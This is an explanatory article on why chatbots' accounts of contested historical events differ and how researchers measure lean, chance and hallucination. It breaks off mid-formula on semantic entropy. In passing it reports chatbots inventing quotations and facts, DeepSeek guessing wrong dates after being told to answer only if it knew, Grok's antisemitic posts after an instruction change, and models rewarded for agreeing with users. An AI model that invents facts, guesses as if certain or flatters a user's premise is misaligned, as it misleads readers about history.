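# How chatbots' accounts of contested historical events differ, and how to measure the difference

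## What can differ when chatbots describe the past

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that use the text so far to compute which words are likely to come next. People ask chatbots about history much as they might consult an encyclopedia, but a chatbot composes a new account for each question instead of giving every reader the same article. Its account of an event can therefore differ from another chatbot's, or from one it gave earlier.

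A *divergence* is any difference in content or emphasis between two answers about the same event, whatever its cause. Many divergences are harmless, like those between two good textbooks. Others leave a reader with a wrong death toll, or with one government's version of a war and no hint that another exists. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how chatbots produce answers. It also requires attention to dates, because companies often replace their models and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

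### How a chatbot arrives at an account

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) as well as it can. The result is a *base model*. Most companies keep their training text secret, but a few publish it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines OLMo 3, a model whose training text is public. Its developers used 90% of the computing for this stage on a broad web collection and the rest on text they had filtered more strictly.

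A base model's account of an event depends on what people wrote about it, how often, and in which language. An error that many websites repeat can appear as fact, and an episode that few people described can be missing. Training data also includes the wording of governments that publish a lot for free. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched web collections of the kind developers train on and found 118 million articles from state media, which range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to outlets under direct state control. These articles make up 0.2–0.6% of the English collection and 17.8% of the Uyghur one.

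Training text can slant a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. It is harder to say how much of a commercial chatbot's slant comes from its training text, because outsiders cannot retrain the chatbot on different text and compare.

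A base model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on example answers, and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. This *post-training* shapes tone, caution and the handling of sensitive subjects, so it mostly affects word choice and how an answer weighs rival accounts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test built on politicians' social media posts, compared base models with their post-trained versions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma and from zero to 11.4% for Meta's Llama. Neutrality is useful where historians are divided, but misleading where they have refuted one of the accounts.

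Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, go further and place the origin of national bias in this stage. They asked the base and chat versions of seven small open models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as one country shooting down the other's aircraft. In six of the seven, the chat version had moved in the direction one would associate with its maker's country. The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from roughly neutral to average odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur about one time in eight, but a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence. Ceron and colleagues, who examined eight policy issues, instead found political stances already present in most base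 models. Neither team asked about history, and it remains unclear where a slant enters.

Developers also write instructions, called the *system prompt*, which the software places before every conversation and which users do not normally see. These can require the chatbot to give short answers, present several viewpoints or avoid a subject, and a company can change them overnight without any new training. A rule requiring short answers may be enough to make a chatbot omit a central fact. There is little evidence on how system prompts affect answers about history, and the best-known case is political. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the answers of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, moved across the political spectrum as its instructions changed. After an update in July 2025, Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts.

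When web search is on, the program finds web pages and adds passages from them to the conversation before the model replies. This can correct an error from training or introduce a new one. Li and colleagues tested this on four older models, including GPT-4o, with questions about 251 disputed territories. When the search drew on one country's state media, the answers shifted toward that country's claim. State media also often lowered the models' factual scores, while Wikipedia articles nearly always raised them. But the researchers scored the answers by their agreement with Wikipedia, so the comparison favored Wikipedia.

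Last comes the choice of words, which is partly random. The model assigns every possible next token a raw score, the program converts the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the *temperature*, controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose a sentence about Russia and Crimea in 2014 has reached its verb, and at *T* = 1 the candidates are "annexed" (60%), "took" (30%) and "absorbed" (10%). At *T* = 0.5 the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%. As *T* approaches zero, "annexed" comes up every time. One draw also affects the rest of the answer, because each new word depends on the ones before it: a sentence with "took" may go on to soldiers, and one with "annexed" to international law.

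A *run* is one model's answer to one prompt (the text a user enters), and *repeated runs* are answers from the same model to the same prompt. The differences among repeated runs are *chance variation*, which can affect any part of an answer, including the facts. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reported high variability across identical runs, even for top-tier models. Researchers can suppress most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Karell and colleagues did, or measure it, as Ceron and colleagues did by running each prompt 30 times. Measuring it better reflects ordinary use, since ordinary chatbot users can't adjust the temperature.

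### Four answers about one strike

The Seattle General Strike of 1919 is a convenient example because the facts are well documented and few people know them. About 65,000 workers from many trades stopped work from 6 to 11 February to support the city's shipyard workers, who had struck for higher pay. The mayor, Ole Hanson, called it an attempted revolution, and much of the press agreed with him, though historians generally do not. The following four answers are invented examples of what a chatbot might say if someone asked it what happened.

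"In February 1919 some 65,000 workers in Seattle stopped work to support shipyard workers who wanted higher pay. The strike lasted three weeks."

The second sentence is false, as anyone can show with a reference book. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement of fact that is false or has no source, and that nobody instructed the model to invent. Researchers can measure how often hallucinations happen and on which subjects. Conspiracy Watch, a French observatory of conspiracy theories, describes a real case in which ChatGPT said that the Wannsee Protocol, the record of the 1942 meeting at which Nazi leaders discussed the "Final Solution", refers to the use of gas chambers. The protocol does not mention them, though it leaves no doubt about the intent to murder. A Holocaust denier would be unlikely to make this error, since it makes the document more explicit than it is. It still does damage,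 because deniers attack this document and a misquotation gives them something to refute.

"From 6 to 11 February 1919 ordinary business in Seattle came to a halt. The mayor, Ole Hanson, took on extra police and ordered the strikers back to work."

All of this is true, but it leaves out what the strikers wanted. A sentence-by-sentence fact check would find no errors. To catch the omission, a researcher needs a *reference account*, a written version of the event to compare the answer with, and has to decide beforehand which facts in it are central.

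"For six days in February 1919 union bosses held Seattle to ransom so that shipyard workers could have more pay."

The dates and the pay claim are right, and the slant comes entirely from "bosses" and "held to ransom". Someone on the other side could write that 65,000 working people "stood by their brothers in the shipyards". Mild words can slant an account too, but less noticeably. Li and colleagues found that Russian state outlets reported in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones reported that Russia "annexed" it. "Rejoined" sounds mild, but it implies a legal and historical claim.

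"Some describe the strike as a dispute over shipyard pay, others as an attempted Bolshevik revolution. Both views have their supporters, and the truth probably lies somewhere in between."

Both views did have supporters, but the answer presents them as equals even though historians have examined the idea of a planned revolution and mostly rejected it. This is *false balance*, presenting a refuted account and a well-supported one as equally credible. An answer can also make the opposite error and give a single version where historians are split.

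*Framing* is what an account selects, stresses, softens or leaves out while its individual statements remain true. Examples are the missing pay claim, the union bosses and much of what goes wrong in the fourth answer. A quiz on the facts will not detect framing, because people can learn facts from a slanted text. Karell and colleagues gave about 1,900 Americans either Wikipedia text or ChatGPT summaries of the Seattle strike and of a student protest movement, and had ChatGPT slant some of the summaries politically. Readers of the summaries recalled more facts than readers of Wikipedia, whether or not the summaries were slanted. The researchers had made sure the summaries contained the quiz answers, which probably helped.

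None of the four answers, taken alone, shows that a chatbot is biased. Bias here means a *lean*, a divergence that keeps the same direction, for instance toward one country's version, across many events and repeated runs. If a model's wording favoured one of two countries at random, it would favour a given country in a single event half the time, but in all of ten events only about once in 1,024 attempts. The term "union bosses" might appear in one answer by chance. If it appears in nearly every run, and in answers about other strikes, chance is no longer a good explanation.

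### Facts, causes and judgements

The Seattle strike was a *contested event*, meaning a past event with at least two incompatible accounts that each have organised or numerous supporters, whether or not historians regard the matter as settled. The definition does not depend on the quality of the evidence for each account, so it includes the Holocaust, which organised deniers dispute despite overwhelming evidence that it happened. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much this way. It collects 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, and pairs each with a factual account and a documented revisionist one.

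Such a pairing needs a *settled record*, meaning facts about an event that a court, an official inquiry or a clear consensus of historians has established. A settled record can still be incomplete. On its own subject, the UCL Centre for Holocaust Education's *Research Digest 2* says that historical knowledge can never be complete, but that a core of it is essential.

How much two answers can differ without either being wrong depends on the kind of question. "How many people died?" has one true answer, even if nobody knows it. If the records survive, a chatbot that gives a different number from the one they show is wrong. If they don't, historians estimate a range, and an answer outside that range needs new evidence.

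The question "Why did it happen?" leaves more room for disagreement. Two historians can accept every fact about the Seattle strike and still disagree on how much weight to give wartime wage controls and radical politics. Evidence can rule out a cause, but it seldom settles how to rank the remaining causes. The answer to "Who was to blame?" also depends on a standard of right and wrong, and people who hold different standards may never agree. A court can settle guilt under the law it applies, but legal guilt is narrower than blame.

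Ülgen (2025), in *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, put a question of this last kind to five now-outdated models, asking whether NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen answered that it had moral grounds but was not fully legal. Llama 3 condemned it outright, and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, called it a hegemonic war. The French model Mistral 7B answered that it was lawful. Because the prompt required a firm position, the answers may differ more than they would for an ordinary user. A *grader*, the person or AI model that scores an answer, cannot simply mark four of these five wrong, but can check the facts behind them. The UN Security Council had not expressly authorised the bombing, so an answer that claimed it had would be wrong whatever its verdict.

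### How many people ask

Chatbots are now an ordinary way to look things up. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, so many people read an AI-written account of an event without asking for one. When Karell and colleagues typed "seattle general strike" into Google, a summary from one of its Gemini models appeared at the top of the page. In another survey, Pew found that 54% of US teenagers use AI to help with schoolwork (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*).

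Figures for history alone are harder to find. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, sorted 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025 by topic. "Society, Culture, and History" was the fifth most common, but that label covers more than the past. The most specific figures are about the Holocaust. Makhortykh's *The Mnemonic Paradox* reports a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country, in which 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans had used chatbots for information about the Holocaust. English pupils may be warier. In the UCL Centre for Holocaust Education's *Safer Internet Day* (2026), which draws on research with 2,778 school students, 86.1% had never used a chatbot to learn about the Holocaust, and 62.1% had little or no trust in chatbots.

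## Four views of why the accounts differ

Suppose one chatbot writes that Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and another writes that Crimea rejoined Russia. The second model may lean toward the Russian account because of its maker or its training text. It may have produced an unlikely word by chance, or the user's question may have prompted the Russian version. Or there may be no neutral wording to compare "rejoined" against. All four explanations have defenders, and some researchers defend more than one in the same paper.

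### A built-in lean

Any choice made in building a model, from its training text to its system prompt, can favour a worldview even if nobody intends it. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) defend this explanation most fully in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

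The opening request was plain, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", so it gave no hint that the user wanted a verdict. It is harder to rule out that the models had absorbed what people write in each language. But when Buyl and colleagues compared American models in English only, Google's Gemini was still more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, and Chinese models also differed from one another in Chinese. Neither language nor country can explain these differences, which leaves the companies' own choices. We don't know which choices matter, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

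Bladon and Bent, who trace national bias to post-training, guarded against quirks of the test, such as a model picking whichever country the question names first. They swapped the order of the countries and asked about each invented incident twice, once asking which country had acted more justifiably and once which had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should change its answer between the two questions. The researchers based their main results on the 31 of 79 incidents where the models mostly did so.

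*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports a lean toward the United States in models' accounts of historical conflicts. If such leans are common, a person who always uses the same chatbot will keep getting one side's version, even if they ask again.

### Chance and ordinary error

Some researchers think that much of the apparent lean is noise. *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports distinct ideological perspectives in ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but it put each question to each chatbot only once, which is not enough to separate a national difference from chance variation in wording. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, argues that randomness alone can give two users of the same chatbot different accounts.

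Answers can also be unstable without random sampling. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave opinion-survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a temperature of zero. They then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between national populations. The questions were about values, not history, but the result is a reason for caution about inferring a model's national outlook from one questionnaire.

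*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) supplied much of the theory of ordinary error. Some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, meaning that they can't be worked out from the rest of the text. Kalai and Vempala prove that a base model which matches the statistics of its training text well must invent some of these facts. The error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in the text, so if one birthday in five appears only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more often. Applied to history, this suggests that chatbots will answer more reliably about D-Day than about a village massacre that only one memoir describes.

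Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument by comparing how often a model errs when it writes statements and when it judges whether they are true. Suppose there are a million plausible false statements, and a model counts as judging one true if it gives it a probability above one in a million. If the model judges 300,000 of them true, it will write a false statement more than 30% of the time. On a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are false, the same mistakes would make only 15% of its answers wrong. Their general result is that, apart from some corrections that are usually small, a base model errs at least twice as often when it writes as when it judges.

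Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing raises a model's expected score. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. In the same session it correctly pointed her to an entry about the book in Goebbels' diary. In a later session it told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. That contradiction doesn't favor any country or party, so a bias toward one side would not explain it.

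Thin documentation can also produce errors that several chatbots share. When reliable sources have not covered a subject, a gap researchers call a *data void*, a chatbot with web search has to use whatever it finds. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, uses this idea to dispute the claim that Russian propagandists had manipulated chatbots by flooding the web. Links to the propagandists' sites appeared almost only in answers about details that mainstream news had ignored. If the flooding had worked, they should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. Several chatbots also supported the same false claims, which is unlikely if each was making things up independently.

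### The user's request

On one view, the prompt determines which account a model gives, because the training text contains many accounts of a contested event and the model can produce any of them. Ortu and colleagues found that models mostly kept to the factual account when asked neutrally and mostly gave the revisionist one when told to. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* reports that an instruction to answer as a "Chinese patriot" greatly increased the bias.

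Post-training may encourage a chatbot to adopt a user's assumptions, even without any instruction to take sides. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that developers reward answers people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. For example, the question "Why did union bosses hold Seattle to ransom in 1919?" already contains an account of the strike, and a chatbot that simply answers it has accepted that account.

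This explanation also casts doubt on some evidence for a lean. If researchers tell a model to speak for a country, the lean they measure may come from that instruction. Likewise, when two users get different accounts from their chatbots, the difference may come from the questions they asked.

This view doesn't easily explain the answer to a plain question such as "What happened?", which asks for no particular version. Something else must determine that answer, and a lean could be part of it. Requests for a particular version don't always work either. Khan and colleagues tried to make models answer surveys as people from particular countries would, and got erratic patterns that resembled no human population, even after optimising the prompts. But imitating the opinions of a whole population is probably harder than retelling a well-known revisionist story.

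### No neutral account

An account can lean only relative to some neutral point, and Fisher and colleagues argue that politics has none, because the middle ground between left and right is itself a political position and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Even stating a fact can appear to take sides. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying with the current share may look like endorsing it.

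Even so, they think developers should try to approximate neutrality, because a chatbot can be more or less neutral. It can present every reasonable viewpoint, for example, or label its own slant. Each method has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and giving them all equal space can produce false balance.

Buyl and colleagues accept much of this reasoning, although they also provide the main evidence for a built-in lean. They decline to call any model biased or neutral and describe their results as a map of ideological diversity. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wanted democracies to let rival viewpoints compete openly instead of pretending to be neutral. By that standard, a difference between a Chinese and an American chatbot may be healthy, and the danger is that one or two models come to dominate.

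Even so, not every account is acceptable. Waddington notes that British standards for history degrees require graduates to recognise that not all statements are equally valid. The claim that Streicher wrote *Der Giftpilz* is false under any interpretation.

Waddington also compares training data to an archive, whose gaps even a faithful model will reproduce. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, gives an example in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026). He teaches an excerpt from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S. In August 1944 she wrote about the battle on the Pacific island of Saipan, where many Japanese civilians had killed themselves as American troops closed in. She was in the Japanese countryside and never went to Saipan, but she had learned of the suicides from a newspaper. She vowed to be no weaker than the women who had died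 there. Her family printed the diary privately, and it is not online.

Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. had said in her diary about Saipan. DeepSeek answered, correctly, that it knew of no verifiable public record of the diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini Pro said she was a typist on the island and described how her pride and sense of duty gave way to disillusionment. It also gave the diary an opening line that comes from a Japanese soldier's diary, widely quoted in popular accounts of the battle.

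The chatbots plainly hallucinated these details, but not at random. Most English-language writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle, so the chatbots put Setsuko in the battle. Sand calls this the lowest common denominator problem, in which chatbots rely on the most popular sources and minority voices disappear. The invented Setsuko fits the familiar story better than the real one, who was working as a nanny for an American family in Tokyo two years after her vow.

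Sand acknowledges that the test is small. None of the chatbots appears to have had the diary, so the test cannot show how they treat unusual sources that they do have. A chatbot given the text could quote the girl directly, and *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), a News For Wombats blog post that takes up Sand's argument, allows that there may be a way around the problem. The test does show that an error can lean in a particular direction even if nobody prefers that direction.

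### When all the models agree

Comparing models will reveal nothing if they all repeat the dominant version. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, although mainstream environmental research describes them extensively. She repeated the prompt on a newer model in March 2026 and found the same gap. The models supplied the missing material when she asked about it, so they could have included it, but only someone who already knew it was missing would think to ask.

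Models appear to share errors more generally, so a second or third chatbot's account does not independently confirm the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini tended to err in the same direction on 568 forecasting questions. The suggested causes include narratives and framings that all three learn from the same web.

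How much weaker a second model's agreement is as evidence depends on how one measures the overlap in the models' errors. Suppose two models each answer 80% of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they would agree 68% of the time. Now suppose both models always get half the questions right, and each has a 60% chance of getting any question in the harder half right. They are still 80% accurate, and their errors are still independent on each question, but they agree 76% of the time. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once they accounted for difficulty.

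Their correction has a weakness. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so an error that all the models share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues note that this makes sameness hard to measure in exactly the cases where the models are the same. When they included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement became indistinguishable from noise, and it grew again as they added models from other companies.

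Some agreement also arises because the chatbots are answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models write alike. They found that much of the measured sameness came from comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, though some remained under a fairer comparison. Any two accounts of the Seattle strike will mention shipyards, and two good ones will agree on a lot more, so agreement between chatbots is poor evidence of either a shared lean or truth.

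### What each view predicts

The explanations can be tested against one another because they predict different results when only one part of the test changes.

| What changes | Built-in lean | Chance and error | The user's request | No neutral account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is repeated | Details vary, but the direction stays | Answers scatter, most of all on obscure events | Little changes, because the request is the same | The dominant version keeps returning, with some variation in emphasis |
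| The model | The direction follows the maker | Models make different mistakes, unless they rely on the same poor source | Models give similar answers to the same request | Models may differ legitimately, or all share one gap |
| The language | A lean from post-training may persist; one from training text moves toward that language's version | Errors increase where there is less text | The answer shifts if the language hints at the version the user wants | Each language has its own dominant version, and none is the standard |
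| The wording | The direction survives neutral rewording | Even trivial changes move the answer, in no steady direction | The answer moves toward the version the wording implies | Every wording already selects something |
| The reference account | Scores change, but the gap between models remains | False statements stay false under any sound account | The effect of a loaded question remains | The measured lean can shrink, grow or reverse |

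Changing the reference account affects only the scores, since it plays no part in producing the answers.

Lean, chance and the user's request can all affect the same model. In a hypothetical study, a researcher scores a model's accounts of many border disputes from −10 (entirely one side's version) to +10 (entirely the other's). Its answers to plain questions average +2, with individual runs a few points higher or lower. When users ask it to argue for the side at the negative end of the scale, the average falls to −6. The +2 average is the model's lean, the variation between runs is chance, and the eight-point drop is the effect of the request.

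Someone who thinks no account is neutral can accept all these measurements except the position of zero. If a different reference account moves zero up by three points, the lean of +2 becomes −1 and appears to favour the other side. But the drop is still eight points, and the model's distance from any other model on the same scale is unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare models or wordings without first agreeing on what neutral means.

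The real disagreements are narrower. Those who suspect a lean and those who suspect chance disagree about whether the differences keep the same direction over many events and repeated runs. Sand's example complicates this test, since mistakes that drift toward the most popular story would also have a steady direction, even if the maker had no preference. Whether the lean or the request matters more depends on how a model answers a plain question. The dispute over neutrality is mostly about framing, causes and blame, because few people on any side would reject the settled record. An omission that every model shares is the hardest to detect, since a reference account can be used to find it only if the account's author knew what was missing.

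## Chance, error and hallucination

A difference between two chatbots' answers means little unless we know how much each chatbot's answers vary from run to run. Suppose two chatbots each answer a question correctly in 70% of runs. If a researcher takes one run from each, one will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time, the same rate as for two runs of a single chatbot. Now suppose one chatbot is right in 90% of runs and the other in 50%. One run from each will disagree half the time. Two runs of the more accurate chatbot disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the less accurate one 50%, an average of 34%, so the difference between the chatbots accounts for only the remaining 16 percentage points. A researcher who asks each chatbot only once can't separate those 16 points from the disagreement caused by variation between runs.

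### One chatbot against itself

*Stochastic lies*, the audit of answers about the war in Ukraine, makes both comparisons. In October 2023 four people typed the same 28 English questions into Bing Chat, Google Bard and Perplexity, all of which searched the web. They started a new conversation for each question and used the same university network to limit the effect of earlier chats and location. Two coders compared the 336 answers with reference answers written by three experts on Russian disinformation. Bard's answers fully matched the reference 73% of the time, Perplexity's 64% and Bing Chat's 56%.

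The researchers measured consistency by comparing pairs of runs and counting the questions on which the two runs received different marks. For pairs from the same chatbot, the share ranged from 3% of questions, for two runs of Perplexity, to 53%, for two runs of Bing Chat. The highest figure for two different chatbots was 60%, so switching chatbots could change the answers only slightly more than asking Bing Chat again, though averages would be a better test than these extremes. Some of the differences were large. One run of Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, and another called it a realistic possibility.

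Framing also varied. In one pair of Bard runs, the marks for whether an answer rebutted the Russian claim differed on half the questions. However, all three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre, in which Russian troops killed civilians near Kyiv. Their figures for Russian soldiers killed ranged from 34,000 to 300,000, but the reference range of 120,000 to 240,000 came from Western media and Ukrainian officials during the war, so an answer outside it was not necessarily wrong.

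Later models gave more consistent answers in at least one test. In November 2024, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yes-or-no questions about four mass atrocities. When they repeated all 370 prompts four months later, 96.2% of the yes-or-no answers were the same. The technology had not necessarily become more stable, because a yes or no leaves less room for variation than a free answer about a war in progress, and the 2023 chatbots may have found different web pages from one run to the next.

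*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) measures models' agreement with themselves and with each other on the same scale, although its subject is not history. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. The study scored how far the top fifths of two rankings overlapped, after subtracting the overlap expected from sentence position and length. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 against a second run of itself and 0.20 against Claude Opus 5, from a different company, while the older GPT-4o scored only 0.10 against itself. The typical pair of models scored about 0.09. Choosing what matters in a text is a large part of framing, so these results are a reason to check each chatbot's self-agreement before attributing differences in the facts two chatbots select to national or corporate outlooks.

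### A thousand claims, each asked once

A much-quoted figure for disagreement comes from a study that did not make this check. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave 1,000 claims to five systems: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro both with and without web search. Users had submitted the claims to Lenz, Jordanov's fact-checking company, which had reworded them neutrally. Each system labelled each claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explanation. The systems did not all give the same label on 67% of the claims, and on 21% one system answered True and another False.

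The August revision of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) used newer models, new claims and a five-step scale. All five systems could now search the web and had to give their reasoning before their verdict. They disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, and on 3% the verdicts ranged from True to False. Because the scale changed, the two sets of figures can't be read as a trend.

Both versions put each claim to each system only once, so the share of disagreement due to chance is unknown. It could be large, because a panel of five splits easily. If five copies of one model each gave their usual verdict on a claim in 80% of runs, all five would give it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the panel would split on 67% of claims even though its members are identical. If the copies were as stable as the models in the rerun by Ulloa and colleagues, and equally stable on every claim, the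 panel would split on only about 9%.

The closest comparison to a repeated run in the May data is between the two Gemini systems, which differed only in web search. They gave the same verdict on 75% of claims, compared with 53–65% for every other pair. This suggests some real difference between models, since switching companies changed more verdicts than turning on search did. Chance may explain some of the 25% of claims on which the two Gemini systems disagreed.

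Most of the claims were about other subjects, such as health, politics and finance. History accounted for 131 claims in May and 164 in August, and the systems split on 53% and 54% of them. In both versions, history had the lowest rates of any subject, both for splits overall and for splits of two steps or more (24% and 13%). Many of the history claims may not concern contested events. Two of those with the widest splits in May were about bicycle-riding food porters in Calcutta and the role of a Philippine town in local transport. Here, disagreement more likely comes from thin sources than from rival national memories. Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable, but it has published the individual verdicts, so others can check the counts.

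*Language Models reach higher Agreement than Humans in Historical Interpretation* (Celli and Spathulas, 2025) compared how people and models interpreted historical facts in short texts, and found that models agreed with each other more than people did. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), the task was to label the material using two theories that describe history as a series of cycles, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. People tended to disagree because of personal biases, while models disagreed when they skipped information or hallucinated.

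This doesn't contradict the Lenz result, because the tasks were different. A model that labels a text it has been given does not have to recall facts such as whether a porter in Calcutta rode a bicycle. *LLMs4All* describes a promising way to reduce subjective bias in historical analysis, but Celli and Spathulas found some cultural bias in both the models and the people.

### Do errors gather on less documented events?

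If chatbots err mainly on subjects with little training data, they should make more mistakes about events that few people have written about. Ulloa and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing chatbots' answers about the Holocaust with their answers about the Holodomor (the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine), the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda and the killings under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. They were concerned about what they call *prosthetic denial*, the erasure or distortion of the memory of atrocities by AI. For each atrocity, they wrote nine questions based on themes that deniers use, and asked each question in English and in one other language.

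Of the 370 answers, 37 (10%) were wrong, and 20 of those were about Cambodia. Ulloa and colleagues conclude that models are less reliable on underrepresented atrocities. But their case descriptions also allow the errors to be separated by language, and the pattern then looks different.

| Atrocity | Wrong answers in English | Wrong answers in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | 1 of 45 | 1 of 45 (Ukrainian) |
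| Holocaust | 2 of 45 | 3 of 45 (German) |
| Rwanda | 5 of 45 | 5 of 45 (French) |
| Cambodia | 2 of 45 | 18 of 55 (Khmer) |

In English the models did no worse on Cambodia than on the Holocaust. Nearly all the poor answers were in Khmer, which accounts for about 0.12% of web content. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, failed completely in Khmer, giving replies such as "Angkor Wat" or "Channel". So the results are better evidence that models make mistakes in languages with little training data than that they make mistakes about neglected events. With one event per language, the study can't fully separate the effect of the language from that of the event. Ukrainian is also rare on the web, at 0.44%, yet the models answered about as well in Ukrainian as in English.

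Some of the errors in Khmer leaned in a political direction. Several answers blamed Vietnam for the genocide or called the Khmer Rouge leaders patriots, as Cambodian nationalists and the Khmer Rouge themselves have done. Random guessing would not favour those claims. A model trained on only a little Khmer text, much of it nationalist, could well repeat them, so what looks like a political lean may result from scarce text.

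A few of the 37 errors depend on how the answers were marked. When Gemini was asked in German whether the estimate of 80,000 dead at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated, it said that the estimate was slightly too high because the exact figure was 78,000. A historian had published that figure, but the answer was marked wrong. The printed answer key also gives "no" as the correct answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although Ulloa and colleagues note elsewhere that a tribunal found that they did. This may be a misprint. If the researchers used that key for scoring, they marked some correct answers wrong.

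### How repeated questions expose a guess

When a model has learned a fact well, it assigns most of the probability to one answer. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many plausible answers, and each run may produce a different one. Researchers can use this spread to detect hallucinations without knowing the correct answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and "semantic" means that the method compares the answers' meanings, not their wording.

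For example, a researcher could ask the model ten times how long the Seattle General Strike lasted, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A language model would then group answers that imply each other, such as "six days" and "it went on for six days". "Less than a week" would not belong to that group, because "six days" implies "less than a week" but not the reverse.

Suppose the result is "six days" four times, "two weeks" three times, "three weeks" twice and "a month" once. The share of runs in each group serves as an estimate of its probability, and the semantic entropy is

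*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

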